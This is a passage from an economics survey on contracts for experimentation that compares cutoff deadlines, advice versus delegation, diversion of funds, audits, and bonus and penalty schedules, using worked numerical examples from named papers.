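The principal has to know the agent's bias to set the deadline. If she sets it at 16.5 weeks for an agent whose ratio is really 3, her expected gain is 17.79, less than the 17.88 she would get by ordering 12 weeks for everyone. If she gives a mildly biased agent a deadline of 12.8 weeks, she gets 18.18 instead of 18.27. Both losses are small here, but underestimating the bias reduces her gain slightly more than overestimating it does.

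She also has to know how the priors are distributed, which may be harder. A firm that has run hundreds of similar projects can look at its records, but a funder of unusual research has few comparable cases. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a one-time choice instead of a long experiment, and one of its solutions lets the agent choose freely up to a limit that the principal draws at random. A random limit may protect her from choosing a single limit that suits the actual agents poorly. It is unclear how to combine a random limit with a deadline that moves over many months, since after an unlucky draw she may want to draw again.

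The rule also requires that both parties see the successes, though the agent can see a success first if he can prove it. He has no reason to hide it, because under the cutoff rule a success can only give him more time, and he cannot gain by saving it for later, because each success adds the same number of weeks. The results in *Contracts for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, also hold if only the agent observes success but can verify it. A success that he can fake is far more dangerous, because if one success is supposed to prove that the project is good, a single convincing fake removes the deadline.

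The principal has to see the work too. The calibrated belief falls as if the agent had really tested the project every week, with a good project succeeding at the rate set in the model. If he spent six of the 16.5 weeks repairing equipment, he has tested the project for only 10.5 weeks, and the rule would end it too soon unless the principal stopped the clock for repairs. But if she does that, he has an incentive to report a fruitless test as a repair.

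The most doubtful assumption for research is that the agent's private information is fixed at the start. Researchers learn things every week that never appear in a list of successes. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.62 notices something in week 10 that quadruples his odds that the project is good. If the principal knew what he had seen, she would want to continue until week 21.4, but the rule stops him at week 16.5 unless he can turn what he learned into a public result. Private bad news causes less trouble, because he can always quit before the deadline.

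Guo leaves asymmetric learning, in which the parties learn different things as the project goes on, for future work. *Delegation and Learning* (Datta, 2020) studies a related case with a series of projects. The agent privately sees the quality of each new project and is biased toward carrying it out, while his results gradually reveal his ability. The principal does best by tolerating a limited number of failures. A limit on failures may suit a laboratory that tries many separate ideas better than a deadline does, since the agent can wait for a good idea without using up the failures he is allowed.

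## Keeping the decision and asking for advice, or handing the decision over

The cutoff rule lets the agent decide when to stop, up to a deadline. The principal could instead keep the decision and ask him each week whether to stop. Both arrangements can end the project on the same date when the agent wants to continue too long, even though the second lets her overrule him at any time. If he wants to stop too soon, the results differ, and handing over the decision is often better.

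### Why she follows his advice

The 100-day example of Hörner and Skrzypacz shows how much the agent's advice helps the principal. The 100 days are one unit of time, t is the principal's ideal stopping time, which only the agent knows, and b is how much later the agent wants to stop. If the principal stops at y, her loss is (y − t)², so doubling the distance from t quadruples her loss.

Let b be 0.1, or ten days. She keeps the authority, and he says "wait" until t + 0.1 and then "stop". She stops when he says so, and if he has not said so by 1 − b = 0.9, she stops anyway. For any t up to 0.8 she is 0.1 late and loses 0.01. For a later t she stops at 0.9, which is at most 0.1 too early or too late, and her average loss is 0.0033. Her expected loss is therefore

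0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087

If she gave him the decision permanently, the project would always stop 0.1 too late and she would lose 0.010. Without any advice, she would stop it at 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average.

The principal follows the agent's advice because her own ideal date has already passed when he gives it. He therefore gets exactly the date he wanted and has no reason to mislead her.

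She also has no reason to stop before he speaks. If he is still silent on day 50, her ideal stopping date lies somewhere between day 40 and day 100, and the average of those dates, day 70, is still 20 days away.

She would do much worse if she asked him on the first day when the project should end, instead of asking during the project whether to stop that day. She could then still act on her own ideal date, so he would exaggerate. The most he could credibly tell her is whether her ideal date falls before or after day 30, and she would stop on day 15 or day 65 accordingly. Her expected loss would be 0.031, more than three times as high.

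His frankness also depends on what happens to him afterwards. By saying "stop" he admits he has let the project run ten days too long. If she punishes people for that, he may prefer to say nothing until day 90.

### Plant closures and product launches

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, find the same pattern in a richer model and ask whether the principal would gain by giving up the decision. In their main example, a firm owns an oil well and can start drilling at any time, at a cost of I. Everyone sees the oil price X, which moves at random. Only the regional manager knows θ, the amount of oil in the well. Drilling is worth θX − I to head office and θX − I + b to the manager, so a negative b means he wants to drill later than head office does.

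Drilling can't be undone, so it is better to wait until the price is well above break-even. Head office wants to drill when the price first reaches k × I/θ, and the manager when it first reaches k × (I − b)/θ. The multiple k is greater than 1 and depends on the discount rate and on how the price moves. In one of the paper's illustrations, I is 1, b is −0.25, θ lies between 0.15 and 1, and k is about 1.92. For a well with θ = 0.5, head office would drill at a price of 3.8 and the manager at 4.8.

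The manager recommends drilling when the price reaches the level where he would choose to drill. Head office then works out θ, sees that it should have drilled earlier, and drills at once. As the price climbs and he keeps saying "wait", head office rules out one rich well after another. When the price reaches 9.6, only wells with θ between 0.15 and 0.25 are left, and head office drills without waiting for his recommendation. By then, managers with the other 88 percent of wells would have revealed exactly how much oil there is.

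If the poorest well might hold no oil, head office never reaches such a point. Each time it rules out the richest remaining wells, the rest look like a smaller copy of the original range, so waiting for the manager is as worthwhile as before. Provided his bias is smaller than I, head office follows his advice however high the price goes, so he effectively makes the decision even though head office has all the formal authority. With a minimum θ of 0.15, head office stops listening only if his bias is about three times as large, at 0.74 or more. It then drills at 3.3, the price it would choose if it knew nothing about the well.

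Head office could not improve on this outcome even by committing in advance to a rule about the price at which to drill. Permanently handing over the decision therefore has no benefit, and it does harm if head office would otherwise have stepped in at 9.6. Grenadier and colleagues contrast this with decisions about an amount, such as the size of a project. For those decisions, earlier work found that a principal does better by delegating to a mildly biased expert than by consulting him.

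The results reverse if the agent wants to act early, like an ambitious product manager who wants to launch ten days before head office would. Head office can still wait for its own ideal date after hearing his advice, so he is less frank. The table applies the 100-day example to both kinds of agent and shows how many days the principal typically misses her ideal date by, measured as the square root of the average squared miss.

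| Arrangement | Agent wants to act 10 days late | Agent wants to act 10 days early |
|---|---|---|
| She decides, without advice | 28.9 days | 28.9 days |
| She decides after one report at the start | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| She decides, and he can advise her at any time | 9.3 | 17.6 |
| He decides | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| He decides within a time limit | 9.3 (until day 90) | 9.3 (from day 10) |

Continuous advice is far better than a single report if the agent wants to act late, but no better if he wants to act early. With an agent who wants to act early, the principal should hand over the decision unless his bias is larger than about 33 days. If it is larger, she does better to ignore him. Her best arrangement is to keep the decision for the first ten days and then hand it over.

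Grenadier and colleagues draw the same contrast between plant closures and product launches. A local manager may want to keep a plant open because he would have to move house if it closed. Head office can safely keep that decision and ask for his advice, since the paper's main results also hold for closures. A product manager's advice on when to launch is less useful, so head office has more reason to delegate that decision. A researcher who is reluctant to drop a project resembles the plant manager, while one who finds the project tedious and wants to declare it finished is more like the product manager.

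The outcome depends on the difference between the two parties' preferences, whichever of them is biased. If a funder is too quick to give up, perhaps because failures embarrass her, an unbiased researcher will seem to her to want to go on too long. She will still follow his advice, for the same reason as when he is the biased one, and the project will end on the right date.

The principal can also make a late agent speak sooner by investigating the project herself. If she might discover θ on her own, the agent gains less by holding back, because she may act before he speaks. An independent review therefore helps her even if it finds nothing.

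### The same stopping dates by two routes

The finding that delegation adds nothing is consistent with the cutoff rule, which leaves a biased agent free until a deadline, because the principal can get the same result by asking for advice. In the running example, the deadline comes after 16.5 weeks without success. Suppose the principal never signs such a rule and instead asks the agent every week whether to go on. An agent with a prior of 0.5 says "stop" after 14.0 weeks, and the principal stops. If an agent has not said "stop" by 16.5 weeks, the principal stops anyway. The project ends on the same dates as under the written rule because the cutoff rule is time-consistent.

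The choice between the two arrangements then depends on practical matters that the models mostly leave out. One they do include is babbling, an equilibrium in which she ignores his advice and he gives none worth having. In the running example, she would then stop every project after 12.0 weeks. Compared with the cutoff rule, that would cost her 0.39 of a week's earnings if the agent's benefit-cost ratio is 1.5, but only 0.04 if it is 3. A written promise to leave the agent alone is therefore worth more when he is only mildly biased.

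Asking for advice also takes her time. If each weekly review cost her a thirtieth of a week's earnings, a dozen would cost as much as the mildly biased agent's information is worth to her. Under a written rule, she still has to track successes, but she doesn't have to reconsider the project every week.

She may also be slow to act. A predictable delay does little harm, because if her committee always takes five days, the agent can give his advice five days sooner. An unpredictable delay does more harm. Suppose that in the 100-day example she is equally likely to act at once or after 20 days. The agent allows for the average delay of ten days, so she stops either on her ideal date or 20 days after it. For most dates this doubles her expected loss from 0.01 to 0.02, and she would do better to let him stop the project himself.

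### When the agent learns in private

So far the agent has had all his private information from the start. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) study an agent who begins with no more information than the principal and then learns in private. Like the product manager, he would like to invest right away, while the principal would rather wait for good news. Conclusive news reaches him at a random time, good if the project is good and bad if it is bad, though bad news usually takes longer to arrive. Learning requires only time, and the principal can commit to a rule.

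If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported good news, he would report it on the first day. She therefore has to impose a wait after each early report, even though both would prefer to invest at once if the report is true. The wait has to be shorter for later reports. In Escobar and Zhang's example, a report today leads to investment in five days, while a report tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after the report. Studying the project for one more day then delays the investment by only half a day, and the agent may discover that the project is bad.

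In one illustration, the principal sets a deadline of 2.4 (say, years). If good news arrives at the very start, she waits about 1.7 years before investing. If it arrives after 1.2 years, she waits about 0.8. At the deadline she invests even if no news has come, unless the agent has reported that the project is bad. She doesn't set a later deadline because that would force her to lengthen all the earlier waits.

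If she would lose much more from a bad investment than she would gain from a good one, she should set no deadline and invest only after good news, however long it takes. The agent grows more pessimistic while no news arrives. From some date on, he too wants to invest only after good news, so she can believe his reports and act on them at once. Escobar and Zhang suggest that a drug regulator should be patient in this way, while a company board considering a partly reversible acquisition may do better with a deadline.

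These waits would not work on an agent who wants to continue too long. He might say that he has seen something promising and needs six more weeks, but he would say so whether or not it was true, and a waiting period gives him the time he is asking for.

### When the right to step in changes what he investigates

*Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information*, by Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), shows that keeping the right to step in can hurt the principal, even when she sees everything the agent finds. In the model, the agent can look for proof that a project is good or for proof that it is bad. Both parties want to adopt a good project and drop a bad one, but he leans toward adopting and she leans toward dropping. She can watch what he does but cannot tell him where to look.

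If the agent expects the principal to drop the project once confidence in it falls far enough, he has a reason to look for proof that the project is bad. Failing to find such proof raises confidence in the project, while failing to find proof that it is good lowers it.

Take a case in which a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs 1, and each party gets an extra 0.2 from the decision he or she favors. Proof arrives at a rate of 1 if the agent is looking in the right place, and the discount rate is also 1. The model then gives the following results at two starting beliefs:

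| | Belief of 42% | Belief of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| What he looks for if she cannot step in | Proof that it is good | Proof that it is good |
| What happens if she can step in | He looks for proof that it is bad | She drops the project at once |
| Her payoff if she cannot step in | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Her payoff if she can step in | 0.38 | 0.50 |

At 42 percent, she too would want him to look for proof that the project is good. Without her right to step in, he would do so, but he would keep looking until the belief fell to 24 percent, while she would stop at 32 percent. Her right to step in prevents that extra searching but also makes him choose the wrong search. At 35 percent, preventing the extra searching matters more.

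Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that the principal's right to step in can hurt her only if her interests and the agent's are close. If they are far apart, she would drop the project at beliefs where he would already be looking for proof that it is bad, so her threat doesn't change what he investigates. The proof covers only cases in which payoffs lose value very quickly with delay. With a discount rate of 1, a payoff loses 63 percent of its value in the average time it takes to find proof that exists. A patient research funder may face a weaker version of the problem, or none. The principal also has less need to step in if the agent pays for the research himself, because he then gives up sooner.

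### What she can tell him instead

A principal who has given up the decision may still know something the agent would like to know. Chen and Liu study an agent who decides when to stop but does not know how much a success would be worth to him. The principal knows this value and can prove it to him. She might be a board member who understands the market for a new product, or a supervisor who can judge how well a student's paper would be received.

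Suppose the agent wants to go on too long, and the principal can sometimes confirm that a success would be very valuable. When she says nothing, he becomes less optimistic and stops sooner. In one example, the project has the same success rate, discount rate and starting belief as the running example, but ends at the first success. The principal wants to stop after 12.0 weeks. The agent would work for 23.0 weeks if he knew that a success was very valuable and 8.0 weeks if he knew that it was not. He thinks there is a 37 percent chance that a success is very valuable, and plans to work for 18.4 weeks.

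When the value is high, her best policy is to confirm it 83 percent of the time and otherwise say nothing. When the value is not high, she also says nothing. The agent gets this confirmation 31 percent of the time and then works for up to 23 weeks. The other 69 percent of the time, he stops after 13.0 weeks. On average she gains about 0.3 of a week's earnings. If he had already planned to stop after 13 weeks, she would have done best to say nothing at all.

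If the agent wants to stop too soon, she instead picks a date before her ideal stopping time and sometimes reveals then that a success would be worth little. Her silence on that date encourages him to continue. The optimal policy never needs more than these two disclosures, one before her ideal stopping time and one after it. Chen and Liu find that she can hold back an optimistic agent without committing in advance, but that she must be able to commit to carry out the best policy for a pessimistic one. Otherwise she would release the bad news gradually as she tried to keep him working from day to day.

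### When to take the decision back

The principal should take the decision back once the agent's remaining information no longer justifies the delay of waiting for it. In the 100-day example, she should do so on day 90 if the agent wants to stop ten days late, and on day 70 if he wants to stop 30 days late. With the 30-day bias, the principal's expected loss is 0.054 if she steps in on day 70. If she never stepped in, it would be 0.090, which is worse than the 0.083 she would lose without any advice. If the agent's bias is 50 days or more, he can tell her nothing worth waiting for, and she should stop the project on day 50.

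She doesn't have to know his bias exactly. If she mistakes the 30-day agent for a 10-day agent and waits until day 90, she loses 0.063, which is still better than deciding without him. If she discovers the truth about the project herself, she should act on it at once, regardless of the date she had planned.

She should be more careful if the agent chooses what to investigate, his interests are close to hers, and delay is expensive. In that case she may have to give up any right to step in, because an agent who thinks she might use it will choose his tests with that in mind. If the agent wants to finish too early, she should keep the decision at first and hand it over later.

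## When the agent can divert the money

The agents described so far may run a project for too long, but they spend the principal's money on it. An entrepreneur who controls a budget can also spend it on himself. Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, study a start-up that needs a steady flow of funds from an investor. The entrepreneur has an idea but no money, so the investor can't fine him. The project can succeed only if the idea is good, and the first success pays a fixed prize and ends the project. In any period, the entrepreneur can pocket the funds instead of spending them on the project, which economists call diversion.

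Diversion can include shirking as well as theft. Bergemann and Hege point out that the model works the same way if honest work takes effort the entrepreneur would rather avoid, so it also fits a researcher who draws a salary but does little work.

In this model, projects end too soon because the investor foresees the diversion and stops paying. This happens even though the entrepreneur has a reason to prolong the project, since success cuts off the funds.

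### A second try that nobody will fund

A two-period example, simplified from the model, shows how this happens. The belief that the project is good starts at 0.5. A good project succeeds with probability 0.5 in each funded period. Funding each period costs 1 unit, the prize is 10, and nobody discounts the future. Investors compete, so the entrepreneur keeps whatever his investor does not need to break even.

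| | First try | Second try, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the project is good | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of success | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Expected prize | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest share of the prize he will work for | 4 | 6 |
| Most the investor can then expect | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The second try is worth making, since it brings in 1.67 on average and costs 1. But the entrepreneur can have 1 unit for certain by diverting the money, so he will work only if his share of the prize, multiplied by the chance of success, is at least 1. The chance is 1/6, so his share must be at least 6. That leaves the investor at most 4, or 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 on average, in return for 1, so she refuses.

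The first try goes ahead. The investor needs 4 of the prize to break even, and the entrepreneur keeps 6, which is worth 1.5 to him.

In general, the expected prize from the last try must be at least twice the cost of the try, enough to repay the investor and to match what the entrepreneur could take. If R is the prize (here 10) and c is the cost of a period divided by a good project's chance of success in that period (here 1/0.5 = 2), it is efficient to continue until the belief that the project is good falls to c/R, or 0.2. Funding stops earlier, at 2c/R, or 0.4.

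The project would be worth 2.0 units at the start with both tries, but it is worth only 1.5 with one. The entrepreneur bears the whole loss, because the investor breaks even in either case. He would gladly promise to use the second payment honestly, but the investor has no reason to believe him.

Under Guo's cutoff rule, weak projects run too long. When the entrepreneur can divert the money, by contrast, the investor has to pay the entrepreneur not to take it, and a project with modest prospects cannot cover that payment.

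The result depends on how much the entrepreneur values the money he diverts. If a diverted unit were worth only 0.6 to him, perhaps because he had to hide it, a share of 3.6 would be enough to make him work on the second try. The investor could then expect 1.07, so she would fund it. In this example, the second try goes unfunded only if he values a diverted unit at more than about two-thirds of its face value.

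### The price of the funding still to come

Before the last try, the entrepreneur also has future funding to protect. Suppose the starting belief is 2/3 instead of 1/2. One failure takes it to 1/2, where the investor will pay for one more try, worth 1.5 to the entrepreneur. If she cannot see what he does with the money, he will work on the earlier try only for an expected reward of at least 2 units:

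| What the reward has to cover | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The money he could pocket now | 1.0 |
| The later try, which he loses if he succeeds now (1/3 × 1.5) | 0.5 |
| The better odds he would see in the later try if he diverted now | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The last item comes from what only the agent would know. If he diverts the money, he learns nothing from the lack of success and still puts the chance of a good project at 2/3. The investor thinks he has worked and failed, so her belief falls to 1/2. She then accepts terms that give him 6 of the prize. Those terms are worth 1.5 to him at her belief and 2 at his own. Bergemann and Hege call the extra 0.5 a learning rent. It is an information rent that he can create by not doing the work.

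His chance of success on this try is 1/3, so he needs a 6-unit share of the prize to expect 2 units. If no further funding were possible, he would work for a 3-unit share, so the prospect of a single later try doubles what he requires. The investor needs another 3 units to break even, for a total of 9, so a prize of 10 is just large enough.

Each additional try makes the earlier ones more expensive, because the entrepreneur has more to lose by succeeding early. A long funding horizon can therefore be unaffordable even if every try is worth its cost.

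### When the investor can see the diversion

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, compare two modes of finance and find that monitoring how the money is used can make matters worse. In relationship financing, the investor sees whether the entrepreneur has diverted the funds but cannot prove it, so no contract can penalize him for it. In arm's-length financing, she does not see whether he has diverted them.

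The starting belief is again 1/2, and two periods are available. If the entrepreneur works honestly in the first period, he can expect 1.5, and a failure ends the funding.

Suppose instead that he diverts the first payment, which gives him 1 unit, and the investor sees it. Nobody has tested the project, so both still put its chances at 1/2. She can still break even on another try, so she funds him again. He works this time and expects 1.5, for a total of 2.5. That is more than he gets from honest work, so he would divert the first payment. To stop him, she would have to let him keep the entire prize.

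If she does not see the diversion, she takes the lack of success as bad news, so her belief drops to 1/3 and she refuses to pay again. He ends up with 1 unit, less than the 1.5 he could expect from honest work, so he works.

| What the entrepreneur does with the first payment | Diversion seen | Diversion unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Diverts it | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The investor can't tell whether the agent has done the work, so each payment that brings no success lowers her belief in the project, whether or not he has done it. After enough payments she will refuse to continue, which gives the project a deadline. She doesn't have to bind herself to that deadline, because by then she will think the project is too weak to continue.

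### How funding slows to a trickle

An investor who sees the diversion has no such deadline. If the project has no fixed end, the entrepreneur could divert one payment after another and ask for more each time, with the belief still at 1/2. She can protect herself only by making him wait for the next payment.

Honest work is worth 1.5 to the agent, and diverting the money is worth 1 plus the value of asking again. He therefore works honestly only if asking again is worth no more than 0.5. If both parties discount the future by 2 percent per period, asking again is worth exactly 0.5 when the investor pays with a probability of 1 percent each period. The agent then waits about 100 periods on average for a single try. The investor is willing to make him wait because she only breaks even when she pays.

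The same calculation for more promising projects gives the chance of funding in each period:

| Current belief | Diversion seen | Diversion unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

In Bergemann and Hege's continuous version, these chances become a rate of spending. If the investor can see diversion, the rate falls as the project disappoints and reaches zero at the stopping belief of 0.4. In this example, even a project known to be good would receive money only 12 percent of the time. It could get full funding only if the prize were at least 54 instead of 10, because otherwise the entrepreneur could do better by diverting the funds forever.

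Patience makes the problem worse. If the discount rate were 1 percent instead of 2, each chance in the middle column would be half as large, because a patient entrepreneur minds waiting less. Bergemann and Hege contrast this with the usual theory of repeated dealings, in which patient parties often cooperate more easily.

Arm's-length financing can also be slow, but at the start of the project. Suppose the belief starts at 0.89, so that three more fully funded tries would follow a failure. The entrepreneur could then expect 6.14 from working honestly throughout, and 6.39 from diverting the first payment and working afterwards. With so many chances ahead of him, he has little reason to use the first one. Bergemann and Hege find that the investor may have to fund such a project slowly at first and faster as the end approaches.

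### Is it better not to look?

In 2001, Bergemann and Hege proved that arm's-length funding is at least as fast as relationship funding at every belief. In their abstract, they called arm's-length contracts preferable "in a Pareto sense", meaning that someone gains from them and nobody loses.

Bergemann and Hege had removed that claim from the abstract by October 2004. The abstract of the published article, *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005), describes a trade-off instead. An investor who sees what happens cannot commit to stopping, while one who doesn't see it has to pay information rents. In all these versions, funding ends too early in both modes.

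The 2001 paper had already limited its ranking to projects without a fixed end. If a project had to finish by a sufficiently early date, the investor would have less need for the deadline that her ignorance provides, and the learning rent would eventually matter more. The ranking also assumes that she cannot start watching halfway through, which Bergemann and Hege think is plausible if she lacks the expertise to judge what the entrepreneur is doing.

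The ranking can also change with who sets the terms. Suppose the investor makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, the belief starts at 2/3, and the project can have at most two tries. On the last try she offers the entrepreneur just enough to make him work, which is worth 1 unit to him if they hold the same belief. If he has secretly diverted the first payment, he is more optimistic than she is, and the same offer is worth 1.33 to him. She therefore has to promise him 5 units of the prize to keep him honest on the first try if she can't see diversion, but only 4 if she can, so in this case she should watch.

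### When the investor makes the offers

Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a principal who cannot see what the agent does and cannot commit to future funding. Unlike Bergemann and Hege's investor, she makes the offers, so she can profit from the project and has a reason to limit the agent's pay.

The example that starts at 2/3 shows her difficulty. If she could promise to fund only one try, the entrepreneur would work for 3 of the prize. She would keep 7 and earn an expected profit of 7/3 − 1 = 1.33. But after a failure, a second try would bring her a further profit of 0.5, so she would break the promise. The entrepreneur knows this and demands 5 on the first try. Being able to fund him again therefore lowers her total expected profit from 1.33 to 1.00, even counting the second try.

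Hörner and Samuelson call this a dynamic agency cost: the more the agent expects to gain after a failure, the more the principal must pay him to work now. The principal may therefore delay funding. If a delay halved the present value of the second try for both parties, the agent would work on the first try for 4, and the principal's expected profit would rise to 1.17.

A principal who plans to delay funding may prefer to pay when the time comes, just as one who promises to stop may prefer to continue. Hörner and Samuelson therefore look for equilibria, in which neither party would gain by changing its behavior alone. In some equilibria, funding depends only on the current belief, while in others it also depends on what has happened before. The second kind can be better for the principal, and sometimes for both parties.

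In the efficient equilibria, the agent does as much work as possible during an initial period, and the parties then switch to the worst equilibrium available from then on. Because the agent expects little from that later phase, he gains little by delaying work, which makes it easier to motivate him early. The early tries are also the most valuable, because the belief is highest then. The drawback is that the relationship shrinks or ends while the project may still be worth pursuing.

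Bergemann and Hege find the opposite timing for a promising project with unseen diversion, where funding starts slowly and speeds up. In their model, the entrepreneur makes the offers and the investor breaks even on every payment. When diversion is unseen, this leaves only one equilibrium, so the parties cannot agree to be generous early and stingy later.

Bergemann and Hege also find that arm's-length funding can be faster when the investor makes the offers. In the project that starts at 0.89, for example, if the investor leaves the entrepreneur only the minimum on later tries, he has less to wait for, so she can afford to fund the first try at once. A bleak later phase helps for the same reason in Hörner and Samuelson's model.

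### Funders who can commit, replace or check

Real funders sign multi-year agreements, dismiss managers and audit accounts. Bergemann and Hege (1997) consider each of these remedies, and each has limits.

A long-term contract lets the investor use profits from early tries to cover losses on later ones. In the original example, with a starting belief of 1/2 and a prize of 10, she would still lose 0.5 on average over two tries, because keeping the entrepreneur honest would require promising him 7 of the prize if the first try succeeds and 6 if the second does. With a prize of 11.5, a contract covering both tries would earn her a small profit, even though she would refuse to fund the second try if it had to break even on its own. Bergemann and Hege show that long-term contracts can extend funding in this way but may still end it before the efficient date.

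Public funders often commit only partly to a project. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, reports that the US National Institutes of Health generally sets the amount for each year when it makes the award, but uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue funding the project.

More power to commit can also shorten a project. In the example with a starting belief of 2/3, an investor who makes the offers would use that power to commit to funding only one try. Her expected profit would rise from 1.00 to 1.33, but the project's total value to both parties would fall from 3.33 to 2.33.

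Early stopping doesn't always come from a lack of commitment either. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a project whose progress everyone can see, run by a risk-averse agent whose effort is hidden. Enough work would always complete the project, though it may become too expensive to finish. The principal gives up sooner than she would if she could observe the agent's effort, because motivating hidden effort makes the work more expensive. She also chooses a less ambitious goal. A series of short contracts serves her as well as a long-term commitment.

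If the investor replaces the entrepreneur with a new manager each period, no manager has later payments to protect, so each will work for a reward that matches the money he could take that period. But a new manager can divert money as easily as the old one. In the original example, he too would demand 6 of the prize for the second try, and the investor would still refuse. Replacement can therefore extend funding only down to a belief of 0.4. Bergemann and Hege find replacement worthwhile only if a long-term contract with the entrepreneur would have ended before the belief fell that far.

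If a project has two stages, the principal can use the date of the first success to decide whether to keep the agent and how long to give them. In *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, an agent who completes the first stage early gets a longer deadline for the second, and the principal replaces one who completes it late. Venture capitalists who release money in stages use a similar threat.

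An audit deals with diversion more directly, provided that it produces proof. With proof, the investor can write a contract that punishes diversion, so she no longer has to pay the entrepreneur to be honest. In relationship financing, the investor sees the diversion but can do nothing about it. In the original example, an audit of the second try would be worth buying at any price below 0.67. If it cost 0.3, the second try would go ahead, and the project's value at the start would rise from 1.5 to about 1.78.

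Bergemann and Hege find that the investor should concentrate her audits near the end of the project. A late audit costs less on average, since the project may succeed first and make it unnecessary. It also lowers the reward the entrepreneur demands on every earlier try, because he can no longer expect to divert the last payments.

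## Bonuses, penalties and the timing of rewards

The entrepreneur who could divert funds had no money of his own, so his investor could not charge him a fee or fine him. Halac and colleagues study a principal who can do both and who can commit to a contract in advance. Their agent works only for pay and has no intrinsic wish to continue. The model therefore shows how to use pay to get the right amount of work from an indifferent agent, but not how to restrain one who wants to keep going.

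### How long each agent should work

A success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. In each period the agent either works, at a cost of c, or shirks, and the principal can't see which. If he works on a good project, he succeeds with probability λ, which measures his ability. He knows his ability, but she knows only how common high ability is. Both start with the same belief about whether the project is good.

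As in other models that end at the first success, work is efficient as long as the belief times λ is at least c, however patient the two parties are. With a starting belief of 0.5 and an effort cost of 0.06, the chance of success in each period, if none has come before, is as follows:

| Period | Belief, ability 0.2 | Chance of success | Belief, ability 0.5 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
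| 1 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.078 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.029 |

The less able agent should work for four periods and the more able one for three. Ability makes each attempt more productive, but it also makes each failure stronger evidence against the project. When ability is low, the first effect is stronger, so a more able agent should work longer. An agent with an ability of 0.1 should never start, and one with 0.25 should work for five periods. When ability is high, the second effect is stronger, and an agent with an ability of 0.9 should stop after two.

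### Why one hidden fact costs nothing

If the principal knows the agent's ability but can't see his effort, she can sell him the project. He pays a fee equal to its expected value, net of his effort, and she pays him 1 for a success. He gains what a success is worth, so he works for the efficient time, and the fee gives her all the profit.

Suppose instead that she can see his effort but doesn't know his ability. She can pay him c for each period of work and nothing for results. He breaks even under any contract, so he has no reason to lie about his ability, and she can set the efficient stopping time for each type.

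If both the agent's ability and his effort are hidden, neither solution works. Selling the project at a price that a low-ability agent would accept gives a high-ability agent a bargain, and the principal can't pay for effort she can't see. A high-ability agent can also imitate a low-ability one. If his ability is 0.3 and the other's is 0.2, he can succeed just as often while working only two-thirds of the time. She therefore has to leave him an information rent, a surplus he keeps because of what he knows.

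### A penalty schedule, worked out

With a starting belief of 0.5, an effort cost of 0.08, abilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and a discount factor of 0.9 (a payment next period is worth 90 percent of one today), the efficient stopping times are two periods for the low-ability agent and three for the high-ability one.

A two-period contract for the low-ability agent could pay him an advance and fine him for each period without success. In the second period, working costs him 0.08 and gives him an 8.9 percent chance of success. He will work only if the penalty for failing is at least 0.08/0.089, so the second penalty is 0.9.

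The first penalty can be much smaller. Success is possible only if the project is good, and in that case an early success also spares him the second period, where he would spend 0.08 on effort and pay the 0.9 penalty with probability 0.8. His expected cost there is 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting. Work in the first period has a 10 percent chance of success, so a success must be worth 0.8 to him to make him work. Avoiding the second period is already worth 0.72, so the first penalty only needs to be 0.08.

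In general, with δ for the discount factor and β for the belief in the period concerned, the penalties are

last period: c/(βλ)
every earlier period: (1 − δ) × c/(βλ)

They rise over time because the belief falls, and they jump at the end because no later penalty remains to motivate him.

The principal can get the same result with bonuses. The agent pays a small fee at the start and receives 0.89 for a success in the first period or 0.90 for one in the second. The table gives his net receipts, discounted to the start.

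| Outcome | Advance of 0.793, penalties of 0.08 and 0.90 | Fee of 0.008, bonuses of 0.89 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in period 1 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Success in period 2 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| No success | −0.008 | −0.008 |

Halac and colleagues prove that every contract in their model can be rewritten as either a bonus contract or a penalty contract, because only the total transfer for each outcome matters. The two kinds differ if the agent can quit. An agent who has already received an advance would rather leave than face the penalties, whereas one who has paid a fee upfront has a reason to stay and earn the bonuses. Publishers use something like the penalty contract when they reclaim an advance for a book the author never delivers. The bonus contract resembles contract farming, in which a company sells seed to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at set prices.

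It may seem odd to pay more for a later success. If the first period were the only one, a bonus of 0.80 would be enough. But if the agent can earn 0.90 next period, he would rather rest now and try then. The first bonus has to be an average of the two figures, weighted by the discount factor:

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89

The bonus needed for a single period rises as the belief falls, so the series of bonuses also rises. If nobody discounts the future, the agent loses nothing by waiting, and the bonus has to be 0.90 in both periods.

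Field trials could test this prediction. Halac and colleagues discuss an experiment in Zambia that paid farmers according to how many newly planted trees survived a year. By then, 35 percent of the farmers who had paid for the trees had none left. Based on the model, rewards along the way, tied to the date of success, might keep more people going.

### Why the less able agent stops too early

The advance of 0.793 just covers the low-ability agent's expected effort and penalties. A high-ability agent who took the same contract would fail less often and keep 0.0615 on average. The principal has to give him that much under his own contract, or he will pretend to be less able. The rent depends on how long she lets the low-ability agent work:

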